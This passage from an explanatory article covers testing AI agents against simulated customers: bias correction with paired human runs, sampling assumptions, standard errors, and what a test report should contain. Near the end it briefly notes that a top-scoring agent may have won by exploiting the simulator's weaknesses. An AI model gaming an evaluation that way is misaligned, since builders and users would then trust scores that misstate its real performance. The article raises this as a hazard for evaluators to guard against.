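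Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what human participants cost. The conversations Dou and colleagues collected cost about $11 each, and simulated ones cost less than 3% of that. At those prices, the 49 extra human runs in the example would cost about $540, while the 1,100 simulated runs replacing them would cost up to about $360. Crowd workers are cheap enough that a builder might prefer to recruit more of them. With diplomats or professional negotiators, the same 49 runs could cost many thousands of dollars.

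The correction also adds little if the human runs are already enough to answer the question. Suppose a builder needs to know only whether the agent succeeds with at least half of real customers. If it succeeds in 62 of 100 human runs, the 95% confidence interval is 0.52 to 0.72, so the builder can conclude that it does.

### What the correction assumes

The paired scenarios have to be drawn at random from the same set as the scenarios in the other simulated runs. Suppose a simulator inflates the success rate by 0.20 on hard scenarios and by 0.08 on easy ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. The average inflation is 0.14, so a raw score of 0.75 should be corrected to 0.61. A builder who gives people only the easy scenarios will subtract 0.08 and report 0.67.

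The builder can choose hard scenarios more often, as long as the chance of choosing each scenario is known and the calculation weights the scenarios correctly. Hullman and colleagues describe a related method, design-based supervised learning, that does this. It suits tests with a fixed list of tasks, because the simulator can run every task while people do a random subset.

The participants also have to represent the target population. Suppose the 62% in the example combines a success rate of 66% with younger customers and 50% with older ones, and three quarters of the participants were young. If only 40% of the shop's real customers are young, the human success rate should be 0.4 × 66 + 0.6 × 50, or 56.4%. The builder can correct the imbalance by reweighting if each group's share of customers is known, but reweighting can't account for experienced negotiators if none took part.

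The builder also cannot use the same human runs both to tune the simulator and to correct its scores. Tuning would make the simulator look more accurate on the paired scenarios than on the other 1,000, so the correction would be too small. Results from the same participant tend to be similar, and the standard error should account for this. If 25 people each complete four scenarios, treating the results as 100 independent ones makes the score look too precise.

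Each agent needs its own human sample, because the score error depends on the agent. Suppose a second agent succeeds with 70% of simulated people. Subtracting the first agent's 14-point error would give it a score of 0.56, below the first agent's 0.61. But if the simulator inflates the second agent's score by only 4 points, its true score is 0.66, higher than the first agent's. A new version of an agent counts as a new agent. If only the simulator changes, the human results remain valid, and the builder only has to repeat the simulated runs, including those in the paired scenarios.

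Comparing two agents takes more data than scoring one. If each corrected score has a standard error of 0.040 and the samples are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.057, so an observed gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Detecting that gap reliably would take many hundreds of human runs per agent, although giving both agents the same scenarios would remove some of the noise.

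### What a test report should contain

A reader can judge a score from a test with simulated people only if the report describes those people as well as the agent. The table uses invented details to show what a report on the example agent might include.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Adult customers of one online shop, who know that the assistant is an AI |
| Simulator | Model name and dated version, full prompt, temperature and reasoning setting |
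| Scores with three simulators | 0.75, 0.71 and 0.79 |
| Human sample | 100 customers, one random scenario each, with their own goals and a small bonus |
| Score with people | 0.62 from the human runs and 0.61 after correction, standard error 0.040 |
| Ranking of four agents | First with every simulator, second with people |
| Claims based on simulation alone | Success by product type, and effect of a longer return policy |

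Providers change their models, so a later team can't reproduce a score without knowing which version of the simulator played the customer. *Lost in Simulation* recommends reporting results with several simulators, since the choice of simulator can change an agent's score.

*Wrong Together* (2026) examines whether disagreement between simulators can show which results need checking with people. Its rule keeps a simulated estimate if the simulators disagree by less than a threshold and otherwise sends it to people to assess. The rule takes little effort to apply, but it can't catch an error that all the simulators share. If three simulators gave an agent 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76 and people gave it 0.61, the rule would keep the wrong estimate.

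Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. They recommend reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same, and showing the simulator's behaviour, the agent's success and the users' ratings separately.

A simulator that scores well for realism still needs the check on rankings. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as a changed goal or a habit of approving broken work. Three existing sets of quality checks detected only five or six of the ten, and their combined scores were higher for users told to accept broken work than for unaltered ones. When the researchers compared six simulators using their new set of measures, the simulator that behaved most like real users was not the one that best reproduced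 a reference ranking of agents.

If a report lists the claims that rest on simulation alone, readers know which findings to treat as provisional. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that used language models to repeat 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. A simulated test of many agents, prompts or bargaining tactics could also show differences that don't exist with human counterparts.

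Simulated runs can still narrow a long list of agents before the most promising ones are tested with people. But the agent with the highest simulated score may have come first partly because it exploits the simulator's weaknesses, so a builder who cuts twenty agents to three should test all three with people, not just the top scorer.
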